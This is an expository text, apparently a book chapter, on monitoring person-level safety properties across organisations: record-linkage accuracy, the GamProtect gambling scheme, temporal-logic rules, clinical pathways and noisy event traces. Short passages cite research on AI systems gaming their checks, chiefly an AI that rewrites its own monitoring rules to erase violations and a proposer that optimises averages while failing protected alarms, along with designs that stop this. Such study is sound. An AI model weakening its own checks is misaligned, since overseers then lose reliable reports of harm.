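*Transforming Football Data into Object-centric Event Logs with Spatial Context Information* calls the duplication convergence, the muddled connections divergence and the missing events deficiency.

The same paper (2025) presents object-centric logs as a way to reduce these faults. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) gives business examples of the first two faults. When one payment settles several invoices, a log flattened by invoice shows more payments than the firm received. When one purchase order needs several pickups and deliveries, a log flattened by order no longer shows which pickup led to which delivery.

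Duplicate events cause no errors when a monitor reads one person's trace at a time, but they inflate totals across traces. A £50 deduction from a couple's joint benefit appears in both partners' traces, so a program that adds the traces together counts £100. It is therefore better to store the full log and flatten it separately for each property, around what *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) calls a viewpoint.

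An analyst could instead treat everything connected as one case, but a shared object can merge unrelated cases. In a hospital, all of one radiologist's patients would become a single case. Kumar avoids this by choosing a primary type of object and ignoring shared resources. In a log of 1,000 events from a firm that ships goods, the primary type is the order, and orders belong to the same case if a chain of shared packages connects them. The log's 114 orders form 40 cases, the largest of which contains 11 orders.

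This method treats the customer as an attribute of an order, so the 17 customers' histories are spread over 40 cases. That suits a warehouse, but it would not suit a check on what happens to customers. Kumar's statistical guide is that a good primary type should appear in at least half of all events, and that fewer than 30 per cent of events should involve more than one instance of it. Customers easily meet both criteria in the paper's eight sample events, each of which names exactly one customer. The data would allow either choice, so someone has to decide whether the order or the customer matters.

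### Building the trace

Building a trace for the nodule patient starts with gathering events from the hospital, the insurer and the reminder service. The builder also needs each system's schedule of what it was supposed to do, because the reminder that never went out left no event.

The next step is to decide which records belong to her. *Aggregating Pre‐Hospital and In‐Hospital Databases of Trauma Patients* describes how one team matched ambulance records to hospital records. The program compared each hospital record with ambulance records from within a 24-hour window, excluding any with a different recorded sex. It gave each remaining pair a combined score based on how many letters differed between the names and how close the ages and times were. It then accepted pairs in order, from the best score to a set threshold, and used each record only once. People settled the remaining ties.

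The builder then puts the events in order, which can be difficult because systems often record when someone entered an event instead of when it happened. If the insurer uploads its closures weekly, the closure on day 36 may be dated day 40. The trace would then show the hospital releasing the slot on day 37 for no apparent reason. Keeping both times for each event avoids this.

Finally, the builder marks where records are missing. A trace that lists only events looks the same whether no scan took place or the other hospital sent no records that month. If the trace marks the second case as a gap, the monitor can return "undecided" instead of reporting a violation. Similarly, the program in the ambulance study did not accept a match when a name, age or time was missing and the other details were too sparse.

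### How often matching fails

A linkage error is either a false match, which joins two people's records as one, or a missed match, which leaves one person's records apart. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, measured both errors for two Los Angeles health systems whose main hospitals are five miles apart. Using 849,157 patients whom one system had looked up in the other, they compared two ways of finding the patients the systems shared.

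The first method was the rule-based matching already in use, which compares names, birth dates, phone numbers and other details. The second was a commercial product that turns combinations of these details into codes by hashing, a calculation that is impractical to reverse. A third party compares the codes without learning who the patients are, and a model scores how likely each pair is to be the same person. The customer chooses how high the score must be to count as a match.

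| Method | Shared patients found | Matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, in use | 61.5% | 99.6% |
| Hashed, strict | 30.6% | 100% |
| Hashed, balanced | 92.2% | 99.4% |
| Hashed, permissive | 96.8% | 98.7% |

The middle column is probably too favourable. Bell and colleagues had no complete list of shared patients, so they counted everyone whom either method found, which leaves out patients whom both missed. The hashed method did better mainly because it used Social Security numbers. The two health systems had kept these out of their rule-based matching to protect privacy, but hashing removed that concern, so the numbers could be used.

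A good identifier greatly reduces missed matches elsewhere too. *Impact of linkage level on inferences from big data analyses* reports that linking Korean cancer records to insurance claims by name, birth date and sex missed 28.7 per cent of 916,854 patients, while linking by national registration number missed 0.3 per cent. *Concept and feasibility of privacy-preserving record linkage of cancer registry data* reports that a German project matched 94.2 per cent of 1,437 patients between cancer registries and health insurers, a link much like the one the nodule patient needs.

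Record matching misses some groups more often than others. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a common matching algorithm on four Indiana databases against 62,000 manually checked pairs of records. The algorithm found between 70 and 97 per cent of true matches, depending on the age group and database. For racial groups, the lowest figure is 58 per cent in the results section but 85 per cent in the abstract. Much of the variation came from the databases, and matching was worse where more details were missing. A monitor would therefore give the least protection to people with incomplete records, whom other systems may also serve badly.

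One person can also appear as several people in a single database. Of 93 haemophilia patients in *Evaluation of the completeness of a medical record dataset*, 14 had more than one patient code in a set of insurance claims, and one had six. A monitor that capped a drug's total dose would give the patient with six codes six separate allowances. In *Quantifying emergent drug-resistant TB using laboratory data and record-linkage methods*, four matching methods joined the same tuberculosis patients' results differently, which made it harder to detect that a patient's infection had become drug-resistant.

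### What missed matches do to a monitor

If a heart patient gets his nitrate from one health system and his sildenafil from another, the monitor can detect the combination only if it joins the two records. It therefore finds a fraction r of such cases, where r is the share of true links that the matching finds. That would be about 62 in every 100 with the rule-based matching in Los Angeles and about 92 with the balanced hashed matching.

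Violations that span more organisations are harder to find. If the evidence lies in k organisations and the monitor must link each of the others to the first, it finds

rᵏ⁻¹

of the violations, assuming that the links fail independently. For the three drugs that can together injure the kidneys, each from a different organisation, that is 0.615² ≈ 38 per cent with the rule-based matching and 0.922² ≈ 85 per cent with the hashed one. In practice the failures would not be independent, because a misspelt name can break every link. The monitor would then find more of the violations than the formula predicts, but the same people would go unprotected each time.

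These losses fall on the harms that justify a person-level monitor. Suppose 70 of 100 dangerous combinations each arise within a single health system and 30 arise across two. With r = 0.615, the monitor finds all 70 and about 18 of the 30, or 88 per cent of the total. Each health system could have found its share of the 70 by checking its own records, so the monitor adds only about 18.

For obligations, a missed match causes a false alarm instead. Suppose 1,000 patients are due a repeat scan. One hundred never have it, and 200 have it at the other health system. The monitor reports all 100 real violations, but also wrongly reports every patient whose outside scan it fails to link. With r = 0.615, that is 77 false alarms, so 56 per cent of its alarms are right. With r = 0.922, there are about 16 false alarms, and 86 per cent of its alarms are right.

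False matches are rarer but can be worse. If the monitor attributes a stranger's scan to the nodule patient because they share a name and birth date, it raises no alert and nobody has a reason to look. In Los Angeles, moving from the balanced to the permissive threshold would add about 11,600 correct matches and 1,800 false ones. That might be worthwhile if the monitor prompts a nurse to check a possible drug combination, but not if it closes an obligation automatically.

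### GamProtect: sharing between competitors

Hospitals have a tradition of exchanging records, but rival gambling companies normally keep theirs from each other. Britain's GamProtect scheme joins these companies' customer records. It uses simple matching instead of AI, but it enforces a person-level property: a customer who has told one company about a serious gambling problem should not be able to gamble with any of the others.

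The idea came from the regulator, the Gambling Commission. In a 2019 speech, its chief executive said that operators had only a "partial view of a customer's behaviour" (quoted in Wiggin's *A win (of sorts) for the advocates of a Single Customer View*). In February 2020 the Commission challenged the industry to develop a "single customer view" (Gambling Commission, *An update on the Single Customer View industry challenge*, 2021).

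The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then examined the idea in its sandbox, a service that advises organisations on new uses of personal data. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) describes three proposed versions. In the first, a customer who excluded themselves from one operator would be excluded from all. In the second, operators would calculate a risk score for each customer and share the high scores. The industry started with the third, in which an operator closes an account because of what the customer has said about their gambling.

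The sandbox was a review on paper. The ICO ended it before any test with live data, partly because the operators still had risks to fix. The operators later told the ICO that they had fixed these risks, but the ICO did not check. A trial with four of the largest gambling businesses began in February 2023, according to SBC News (2023).

The process starts when a customer tells an operator that they have a gambling problem, are seeking treatment, will harm themselves or someone else, should not gamble for medical reasons, or want to stop forever because of their gambling. The operator confirms this and closes the account. It then sends the other operators the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. Each operator checks its own customers for a match, closes any matching account for five years and emails the customer. The other operators don't learn which of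 the five reasons applied, although the ICO later saw signs that they might learn this if the first operator left the scheme.

Data protection law requires two separate justifications for this sharing. The operators rely on their "legitimate interests" in protecting customers to share personal data at all. The industry's trade body had argued that the shared details were not health data, because operators would also add customers for reasons other than health. The ICO disagreed, because a person's presence on the list implies a gambling disorder. Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* explains that the operators therefore also rely on a public-interest condition for safeguarding people at risk. According to the article, a person's record can be matched for five years at first and for up to 35 years in total, then stays in an archive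 for seven more.

By September 2024 the scheme had flagged 5,527 people. Miller (2024), a director at the Commission, said in the speech *GamProtect Launch Event* that at least one operator had matched 88 per cent of them and at least two had matched 66 per cent. If these were matches at other operators, as Payment Expert reports, about 4,900 people had told one company about a serious problem while holding an account with another. No test of a single operator's system would have revealed those accounts. This is good evidence that person-level checks find situations that separate checks miss, but it doesn't show how much harm the person-level checks prevented, because some of the accounts may have been dormant and some customers may have moved to companies outside the scheme.

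The scheme had grown to seven operators by the end of 2024, according to its technology provider, GAMSTOP, and 12,778 people were registered by 20 March 2026. Its error rates remain unknown. In *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom of information request, the Gambling Commission would not confirm or deny holding figures on registered people who had still managed to gamble. It held no count of blocked attempts and had received seven contacts about the scheme in a year. The small number of contacts is weak evidence that the matching works, because a registered customer who manages to gamble has little reason to complain. Gamblers can also deliberately avoid being matched by using a second email address or a partner's name, while few patients would try to stop a hospital from matching their records.

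### A record that protects can also police

The main objection to joining people's records is that they can then be used for other purposes. A list of people with gambling problems would interest lenders, insurers, employers, and bookmakers looking for customers who struggle to stop. Arron, a gambling lawyer, reports worries that customers may see GamProtect as an invasion of privacy and that operators may use it commercially. Prescription monitoring scores raise a similar concern, since a doctor can read a patient's score as a warning about the patient's safety or as a reason to suspect them. If people expect to be treated with suspicion, they may stop disclosing problems, and GamProtect has no other way of finding out about those problems.

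One reply is to limit the purpose of the sharing. GamProtect's designers did so during the review by removing debt and trouble at work or home from the original seven reasons for sharing. But a purpose can widen again once the system works. The industry had already sketched the version with risk scores, and Miller spoke of adding "other serious markers of harm" and of making participation compulsory. Payment Expert cites the scheme as a precedent for sharing data about fraud, which would use the same kind of arrangement to catch customers rather than protect them. The proposed fraud system would be separate, so it would not misuse GamProtect's own list, but each scheme makes the next one easier to justify.

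Short retention limits the damage from later misuse because deleted records can't be searched. It works well for properties with a natural end. The nodule patient's trace, for example, can be deleted soon after her scan, except for what the hospital needs to answer a complaint. Addiction has no such end, and GamProtect keeps its records much longer. During the sandbox, the operators planned to close accounts for two years, then raised this to five. The ICO did not review the change, and it found that the draft retention policy did not justify its periods. A customer who has recovered after six years may still be on the list, but deleting records sooner would leave customers who relapse later without protection.

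GamProtect's most distinctive safeguard is that operators share only a flag about a customer and not the betting history behind it, so a rival doesn't learn how much the customer spends or on what. But the flag is itself sensitive, which is why the ICO treated it as health data, and it is hard to check. If a matching error closes the wrong person's account, the company that closed it has no evidence either way and has to ask the company that raised the flag.

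Sharing flags can also miss losses that are alarming only in total. If a customer loses £400 with each of three companies and none of them finds £400 alarming, none will flag the customer. To detect the £1,200 loss, the companies would have to pool the amounts. The ICO suggested that GamProtect consider secure multiparty computation for its matching, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It could also add up the losses. Even then, the companies would learn that this customer is losing heavily, and one of them could respond by offering a bonus instead of closing the account.

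## Writing a property that a monitor can check

A monitor needs both a person's joined records and a rule that a program can evaluate. "Patients with nodules get timely follow-up" is too vague because it doesn't define when the time limit starts, how long it is, or what counts as follow-up. Six rule patterns cover the examples so far.

| Pattern | Example in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Range on a state | Systolic blood pressure stays between 110 and 140 | □(110 ≤ BP ≤ 140) |
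| Deadline after a trigger | A scan follows a flagged nodule within 90 days | □(flagged → ◇≤90d scan) |
| Required order | A case closes only after a clinician has read the report | □(close → ◆ read) |
| Forbidden order | No nitrate in the 24 hours after sildenafil | □(sildenafil → □≤24h ¬nitrate) |
| Cap on a total within a window | At most 4,000 mg of paracetamol in any 24 hours | □(Σ24h dose ≤ 4,000) |
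| At least one success among several systems | A patient who phones gets through to the hospital, pharmacy or insurer within a day | □(call → ◇≤1d (H ∨ P ∨ I)) |

The formulas use temporal logic. The box □ means "always", so whatever follows it must hold at every moment. The diamond ◇ means "eventually", and ◇≤90d means "at some point in the next 90 days". The filled diamond ◆ means "at some earlier point". The arrow → means "if, then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Σ24h adds up a quantity over the previous 24 hours.

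Whoever writes a cap must also decide when the program adds up the total. *Offline Trace Checking of Quantitative Properties of Service-Based Applications* (2014) gives a formula that allows a customer at most three withdrawals in the ten minutes before logging off. The program counts only at log-off, so the formula does not limit a customer who stays logged in. For paracetamol, the program should add up the doses each time a system recommends one.

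The last pattern corresponds to a row of the failure matrix. The pattern's formula is false only when all three lines fail the same caller on the same day, so a tester with access to one line can't evaluate it.

### The nodule patient's rule in full

In words, the rule is that for every person, a flagged nodule is followed within 90 days by a scan or by a clinician's recorded cancellation. In symbols, with ∀p for "for every person p":

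∀p □( flagged(p) → ◇≤90d ( scan(p) ∨ cancelled(p) ) )

Each term needs a definition that matches events in the trace. Here, scan(p) means the scan took place, so the slot the scheduler held on day 4 doesn't count. Only a clinician's entry makes cancelled(p) true, so the obligation remains in force after the insurer's closure on day 36 and the release of the slot on day 37. If the patient declines the scan, a clinician can record that as a cancellation so that the monitor doesn't raise an intrusive alarm.

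Without "for every person" at the front, the rule would require only that some scan follow a flagged nodule, and a stranger's scan on day 50 would satisfy it. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2011) describes a general way to handle this quantifier. The rule's writer states the rule as if only one person existed, then adds the quantifier. As events arrive, the program sorts them into a slice for each person and runs a separate copy of the monitor on each slice.

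A rule can have more than one such parameter. If the patient also has a nodule in her thyroid, a scan of her neck shouldn't satisfy the requirement to scan her lung. Adding "for every nodule n" gives each nodule its own monitor.

Roşu and Chen's method allows quantifiers only at the front of the rule. It can't express "every patient has one clinician who reads all her results", because that rule needs a "there is" and another "for every" inside the first "for every". Separate monitors also can't check that one group of patients waits no longer than another, because that rule compares people. More general languages can express nested rules, but Roşu and Chen warn that monitors for these languages tend to run more slowly.

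If the nodule patient has her scan on day 95, the rule remains violated, because a correct "true" or "false" verdict is permanent, as Bollig proves. The verdict accurately records that her scan was late, but a nurse also needs to know who still lacks a scan. This is one reason to keep a ledger of open obligations beside the verdicts.

### Why a promise needs a deadline

Without the 90-day deadline, the rule would require only that a scan eventually follow every flagged nodule. A monitor could never confirm or refute that rule, though it could confirm a promise of a single scan once the scan took place.

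Amjad and colleagues explain why, using requests and acknowledgements. In the nodule example, the rule could still hold or fail after any finite record. It fails if radiologists keep flagging nodules and nobody scans them, and it holds if every nodule still waiting or flagged later gets a scan. The monitor therefore returns "undecided" forever.

A deadline solves this problem. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) and *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) also treat the longest response time as a number that a monitor can track. A hospital that can't agree on a deadline could therefore start by reporting each patient's longest wait so far, which can rise but never fall.

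Computer scientists call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further sequence of events would settle whether it holds. "The patient never goes more than 12 months without a review" is monitorable because a single longer gap would prove it false, whereas "The patient keeps having reviews, forever" is not. Even if a property is monitorable, the verdict may come too late to help anyone.

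Even with a deadline, the monitor needs the verdict "undecided" for two situations. On day 40, the nodule patient still has time, so a nurse can wait. On day 95, records from another hospital may be missing, so somebody should ask for them. A useful monitor would report which one applies.

Some monitors, called anticipatory monitors, can also report a violation before the deadline. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of a program that must always pick the cheapest concert ticket and is supposed to end up with a particular €100 ticket. Once a cheaper ticket appears, the program can never finish with the €100 one, so an anticipatory monitor reports the failure immediately. No general method can always determine whether a violation has become unavoidable for rules that combine time with arithmetic, but the paper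 identifies restricted classes of rules for which this is possible.

Anticipation works less well for the nodule patient. If, on day 40, the earliest free slot is on day 97, the rule will probably be violated, but another patient may cancel or another hospital may have room. The monitor can issue a warning, but a verdict of "violated" would be premature.

### Clinical pathways as specifications

Hospitals already have many such rules in their clinical pathways, documents that set out a patient's care over time, including medication schedules, target ranges and the order of treatment. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that a monitor check care against these pathways as it happens.

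In their design, an assistive robot goes to the patient when a step is due, checks that the patient is present and takes readings from wearable devices. A monitor on the robot compares the readings with four kinds of constraint:

- ranges, such as a target band for blood pressure;
- the timing and frequency of measurements;
- the order of clinical actions;
- links between devices, such as a fall in blood pressure after the pill dispenser opens.

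Their example is a patient who takes blood pressure pills at 07:00 and 21:00 and has five measurements a day. Readings should stay between 110 and 140, and blood pressure should fall within one to three hours of each pill. For the range, the monitor calculates a margin as well as a verdict:

margin = min(BP − 110, 140 − BP)

A reading of 125 has a margin of 15. A reading of 152 is 42 above the lower limit and 12 above the upper one, so its margin is min(42, −12) = −12. Negative margins are violations, and their size measures severity. The monitor reports a separate confidence score between 0 and 1 for how firmly it can claim a violation. The paper illustrates both with an invented day:

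| Time | Event | Margin | Confidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Scheduled pill | +18 | 0.97 | Normal |
| 08:55 | Blood pressure of 152 | −12 | 0.94 | Change in the patient |
| 15:00 | Measurement cut short | −21 | 0.71 | Equipment failure |
| 21:00 | Scheduled pill | +15 | 0.96 | Normal |
| 21:02 | Unscheduled pill | −8 | 0.42 | Possible tampering |

Severity and confidence are separate because a single anomaly score could be the same for a modest violation that is almost certain and a large one that may be a sensor fault. A clinician should respond to the modest violation, while the possible fault calls for someone to check the sensor.

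Franchini and colleagues also want to use the margins to rank alerts, which is harder to justify. By margin alone, the failed measurement at 15:00 ranks above the high blood pressure at 08:55, although only the second margin is in units of blood pressure. Even within one rule, a reading of 98 has the same margin as a reading of 152, and a clinician may consider one much more urgent than the other. Before alerts from different rules can be ranked together, someone has to decide how much weight to give a unit of each rule's margin.

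The example also shows how a verdict can come too early. The paper explains the 21:02 alert partly by saying that the patient's blood pressure did not fall after the extra pill. But the rule allows until 00:02 for that fall, so it is still undecided at 21:02. Only the limit of two pills a day can have failed by then.

The trace is illustrative, and nobody has deployed the system. Franchini and colleagues say it needs studies with real devices, patients and clinicians, and that translating pathways into formulas is still an open problem. The confidence scores also rely on a statistical assumption that often fails when a patient's condition changes, which is when a clinician most needs the scores.

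The proposal defines safety over the patient's state, but it covers only devices within one ward. It would have missed the nodule patient's problem, which arose between a hospital and an insurer.

### Two precedents for limiting a person's total

Radiation protection has capped each person's exposure for decades. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) apply to both the sources of radiation and the people exposed to it. The commission's advice underlies virtually all national radiation rules.

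ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the numbers in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose that reflects expected harm. A worker may receive an average of 20 mSv a year over a defined five-year period, and no more than 50 in any one year. The usual limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year. These limits apply to the sum of a person's exposures from regulated sources, above natural background radiation. If d(s, y) is a worker's dose from source s in year y, the single-year limit is:

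Σₛ d(s, y) ≤ 50 mSv

Suppose a contractor receives 30 mSv at each of two power stations in the same year. Each dose is below the limit of 50 mSv, but the contractor's total of 60 mSv exceeds it. The system also restricts the dose a person may receive from any one source. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* explains that these restrictions prevent severely unfair outcomes when planners reduce doses overall. They resemble the fixed shares of a paracetamol allowance, except that here the person's total is also limited.

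The "defined" five-year periods allow a high dose around the boundary between two periods. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, with nothing in the other years. Both periods would average 20 mSv a year, but the worker would receive 200 mSv in four years. A rolling five-year limit would allow only 100 mSv. ICRP also requires employers to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so the limits are not the only protection.

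Patients' medical exposure is exempt from dose limits, so the nodule patient's scans don't count towards any limit. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that limits on patients would often do more harm than good. Doctors must instead justify each procedure and keep its dose appropriate to its purpose. Hospitals compare their doses with reference levels for groups of similar patients, as ICRPaedia's *Information for healthcare providers* describes.

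The same problem affects other caps. A limit on strong painkillers could protect most patients but leave a dying patient in pain. An exemption avoids that harm, but the total no longer includes everything the person receives.

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people, offers a second precedent. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and M is a randomised calculation. M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set S of possible results,

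Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For two calculations with independent random noise, it can change the probability of the combined result by at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Privacy losses therefore add across queries, and a privacy budget caps their sum.

Suppose a hospital, a pharmacy and an insurer each publish statistics that include the same patient, each with a privacy loss of 0.5. Each publication can change a result's probability by a factor of at most 1.65, but the three together can change it by a factor of up to 4.48. If the patient's budget were 1, the total loss of 1.5 would exceed it even though each organisation had stayed within its own limit. An organisation usually tracks only the budget for its own data, so even though a person's total can be calculated, there may be nobody to enforce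 a limit on it. The budget also can't reset daily, because nobody can withdraw information that others have already read.

*Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) builds this protection into monitors by automatically adding noise at selected points in a rule. The method would suit a published count of overdue scans but not an alarm about a named patient, because the alarm has to depend on her data and the guarantee limits that dependence.

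### Missing, late and noisy events

Real traces contain errors, and their effects depend on the rule. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish events that are repeated, lost, out of order or corrupted, and study which properties are immune to which kind of noise. A corrupted value can mislead a monitor under any of the six patterns. The other kinds of noise affect a simple monitor, which processes events in the order they arrive, as follows:

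| Pattern | Lost event | Repeated event | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Hides a bad reading | No effect | No effect |
| Deadline | A lost scan causes a false alarm, and a lost flag hides a violation | A second flag may start a new clock | A scan that arrives before its flag causes a false alarm |
| Required order | A lost first step causes a false alarm | No effect | Causes a false alarm |
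| Forbidden order | Hides a violation | A second sildenafil record may extend the ban | May hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
| Cap | Hides part of the total | Counts a dose twice | May put a dose in the wrong window |
| One success | A lost success causes a false alarm | A second call record may start a new clock | A success that arrives before its call causes a false alarm |

*Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) points out that a connection that delivers every event, but in a different order, can alter verdicts without any failure.

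The simplest remedy is to hold events back, sort them by date and then check them. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019) object in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* that this delays alarms the available events already justify. Their monitor accepts events in any order, places them by timestamp, and treats everything it has not received as "unknown". Filling a gap can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false", but it never reverses a verdict. In tests, a prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events a second, depending on the rule. The accuracy of its verdicts depends on the clocks that produce the timestamps. Small clock errors matter little for a 90-day deadline but a lot for two prescriptions issued a minute apart.

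This approach makes some violations much easier to report than others. If two systems have recommended 5,000 mg of paracetamol in a day, the cap is already broken, whatever is in a third system's missing records. For the woman with slurred speech, one successful call is enough to show that the rule held, but reporting a violation requires records from all three lines. The nodule patient's case is harder still, because a strict monitor can never report that she had no scan as long as any hospital outside the trace could have scanned her.

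A practical monitor therefore needs an assumption, such as that a scan is missing if no record of it arrives by day 97. The extra week reduces false alarms but delays real ones, and a record that arrives on day 100 can still overturn the verdict. Staff should be able to tell a verdict that relies on this assumption from one that the records prove.

Delays between systems can also make an agent's own check pass while the person-level property fails. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes an agent that approves a software change because it has received a passing test result, while news of a later failure is still on its way. Similarly, the pharmacy's program could approve sildenafil before it receives the record of the heart patient's nitrate. A monitor that orders all the events by date would find the dangerous combination,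 but a test of whether the program used its information correctly would miss it.

### Who sets the thresholds

The formulas don't specify who chooses the numbers. In radiation protection, ICRP recommends them and national regulators make them binding. In Franchini and colleagues' design, clinicians write the pathway, and the robot can evaluate the rules but not write or change them. For the nodule patient, the radiologist chose 90 days, and the hospital would have to decide how long to wait for late records.

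A single threshold may not suit everyone, and Franchini and colleagues suggest adjusting it to each patient's baseline. This could prevent false alarms, but a personal baseline can also hide long-standing harm. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes a rule that allows each user at most five withdrawal peaks in 31 days, where a peak is at least twice the user's average over that period. Someone who withdraws £1,000 every day has no peaks. A fixed limit would catch this user, so a relative threshold is safer when combined with an absolute one.

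Thresholds also change. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) considers a hospital rule that staff must respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a set time. If staffing or sensors change, the old limit may produce constant violations, and an AI system could propose a new one. But an AI system that can rewrite its own rules may remove the violations by weakening the rules.

In Lanotte's design, the AI system can propose changes to the rule, and a separate program decides whether to activate them. The designer fixes the parts of the rule that no revision may remove and the range of permitted numbers. Each obligation keeps the version of the rule under which it began, so that a hospital can't clear its overdue cases by extending the deadline. If the hospital extended its deadline to 120 days on the nodule patient's day 85, her scan would still be due by day 90.

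### Meeting the target without helping the person

A rule can hold on paper while the person is no better off. The nodule rule allows at least three ways for this to happen:

- A radiologist describes the nodule without flagging it. An "if, then" rule holds automatically when its first half never happens, so no clock starts.
- A clinician cancels a batch of overdue scans on day 89 without reviewing the patients.
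- The patient has her scan, but nobody reads it.

None of these requires dishonesty. A busy radiologist may leave out the flag, and an automated system tuned to reduce violations may favour whichever route is easiest. Extra rules, such as a deadline for reading each scan and a required reason for each cancellation, help with some cases. Others need a person to compare the monitor's figures with the original records. For example, if the number of flagged nodules halves after monitoring begins, someone should reread a sample of scans that produced no flag.

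An average can also hide failures. In a synthetic experiment, Lanotte's AI proposer chose a rule with a success rate of 0.953 overall but only 0.608 for the alarms that the designer had marked for protection. The failure came from optimising the average, since the proposer ranked its candidates by overall performance and never received the figure for protected alarms.

The overall response rate can be high even when the rate for protected alarms is low. Suppose 120 of 1,000 alarms are protected. If 73 of these and all 880 others get a response in time, the overall rate is 953 in 1,000, although 47 of the 120 protected alarms failed. Lanotte requires a new rule to pass both overall and on the protected alarms. A rule that begins "for every person" doesn't average out these failures, but a manager can obscure them again by reducing 1,000 separate verdicts to one percentage.

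## Monitoring a patient along a care pathway

Person-level monitoring is easier to start in health care because hospitals already have clinical pathways, also called care pathways. Each pathway covers people with the same problem, such as a positive bowel cancer test, and assigns tasks to particular staff, often across several organisations. *Using ontologies to facilitate healthcare process mining and analysis* distinguishes pathways from clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments in general. A pathway adapts those recommendations to what one provider can offer. Actual care often departs from the plan, partly because guidelines can describe ideal conditions, as *Enhancing quality and decision-making for care pathways* points out.

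### How software compares a record with a pathway

Conformance checking, a branch of process mining, looks for departures from the care pathway. *Process mining applications in healthcare* describes how the software compares a model of the pathway with a log of recorded events and reports steps that are missing, extra, late or out of order.

One way to do this is alignment, which replays the pathway and the patient's record side by side and pairs up their events. *Impact of Threshold Setting for Event Log Repair on Conformance Checking* names the possible results. A synchronous move is an event that appears in both, a model-only move appears only in the pathway, and a log-only move appears only in the record. For an invented patient with a positive bowel cancer test, the alignment might be:

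| Pathway | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | Positive test | Synchronous |
| None | Second stool test | Log-only |
| GP visit | GP visit | Synchronous |
| Colonoscopy | None | Model-only |

If each unmatched step adds 1, this patient's alignment cost is 2. The second test wasted a little time and the missing colonoscopy could leave a cancer undetected, but both add 1. Some researchers therefore give violations different weights. *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) lists work on this and on patients with several illnesses.

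A patient who is still in hospital has an unfinished record, so a missing last step may not be due yet. *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration* (2026) handles this by aligning only the beginning of each sepsis patient's record with the pathway. However, its software learns the pathway from the hospital's log, so a delay that most patients experience can count as normal.

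### Missing colonoscopies in northern Portugal

A large screening programme shows how much a learned pathway can leave out. *Monitoring Colorectal Cancer Screening at Scale* (Monteiro, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.96 million events from 1.18 million people invited for bowel cancer screening in northern Portugal. The programme posts a kit, the person returns a stool sample, and a laboratory tests it for hidden blood. A positive result should lead to a primary care visit and a colonoscopy.

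The researchers compared 320,330 screening episodes that began in 2022 or 2023 with 135,213 that began later, and followed each for 365 days after the invitation. The models that the software learned from the records had a fitness, which measures how well a model can reproduce the recorded histories, close to the maximum of 1.00. But among people with a positive test who had entered primary care follow-up, only about 60 per cent reached colonoscopy within the 365 days, compared with the more than 90 per cent expected under European guidelines.

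These results are compatible because the models learned from records in which many people never reach colonoscopy, so they treat stopping early as a normal route. Monteiro and colleagues also used a stricter model based on screening guidelines, and a safety check needs that kind of standard. Comparing this year's patients with a model of last year's can show that practice has changed, but not whether patients in either year got the care they needed.

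The study detected such a change. Precision is higher when a model allows less behaviour that is absent from the records. Against the later episodes, it was 0.65 for a model learned from those episodes but 0.45 for the model from 2022 and 2023. People also took 31 per cent longer to return their kits.

Meanwhile, the time from the primary care visit to the colonoscopy centre had fallen by about 31 per cent. Because that figure includes only people who reached the centre, a manager there could reasonably report an improvement even if other patients never arrived.

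These patients were lost between steps that had each worked. The kit came back, the laboratory found blood, and the programme passed the result to primary care. A monitor would have exposed the problem by checking the property that every positive test leads within 60 days to a colonoscopy, or to a recorded refusal or medical reason against one. The deadline comes from a US trial of similar checks, described below. If a woman's positive result arrived 50 days after her invitation, the monitor would report a violation at the end of day 110, more than eight months before the end of the study's observation period. A requirement for a booked appointment within 30 days of the result would raise a warning on day 80.

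Timing should start at the laboratory result, because the 60 per cent figure leaves out anyone whose positive result never led to primary care follow-up. The remaining 40 per cent cannot all be assumed to have been harmed, because the study used administrative records, which can be incomplete, and did not investigate individual cases. Some people may have declined a colonoscopy, or had one elsewhere or after the 365 days.

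### Telling justified departures from errors

Some apparent departures from a care pathway are only errors in the record. In *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026), a study of COVID-19 care, every patient's record satisfied core rules such as triage before discharge from the emergency room. The apparent deviations came from documentation and were more common in emergency stays of less than four hours, where a small timestamp error can put two events in the wrong order. The researchers corrected these timestamps by fixed rules before the analysis. A hospital that does the same should keep the original times, since a correction could hide a step that staff took too late.

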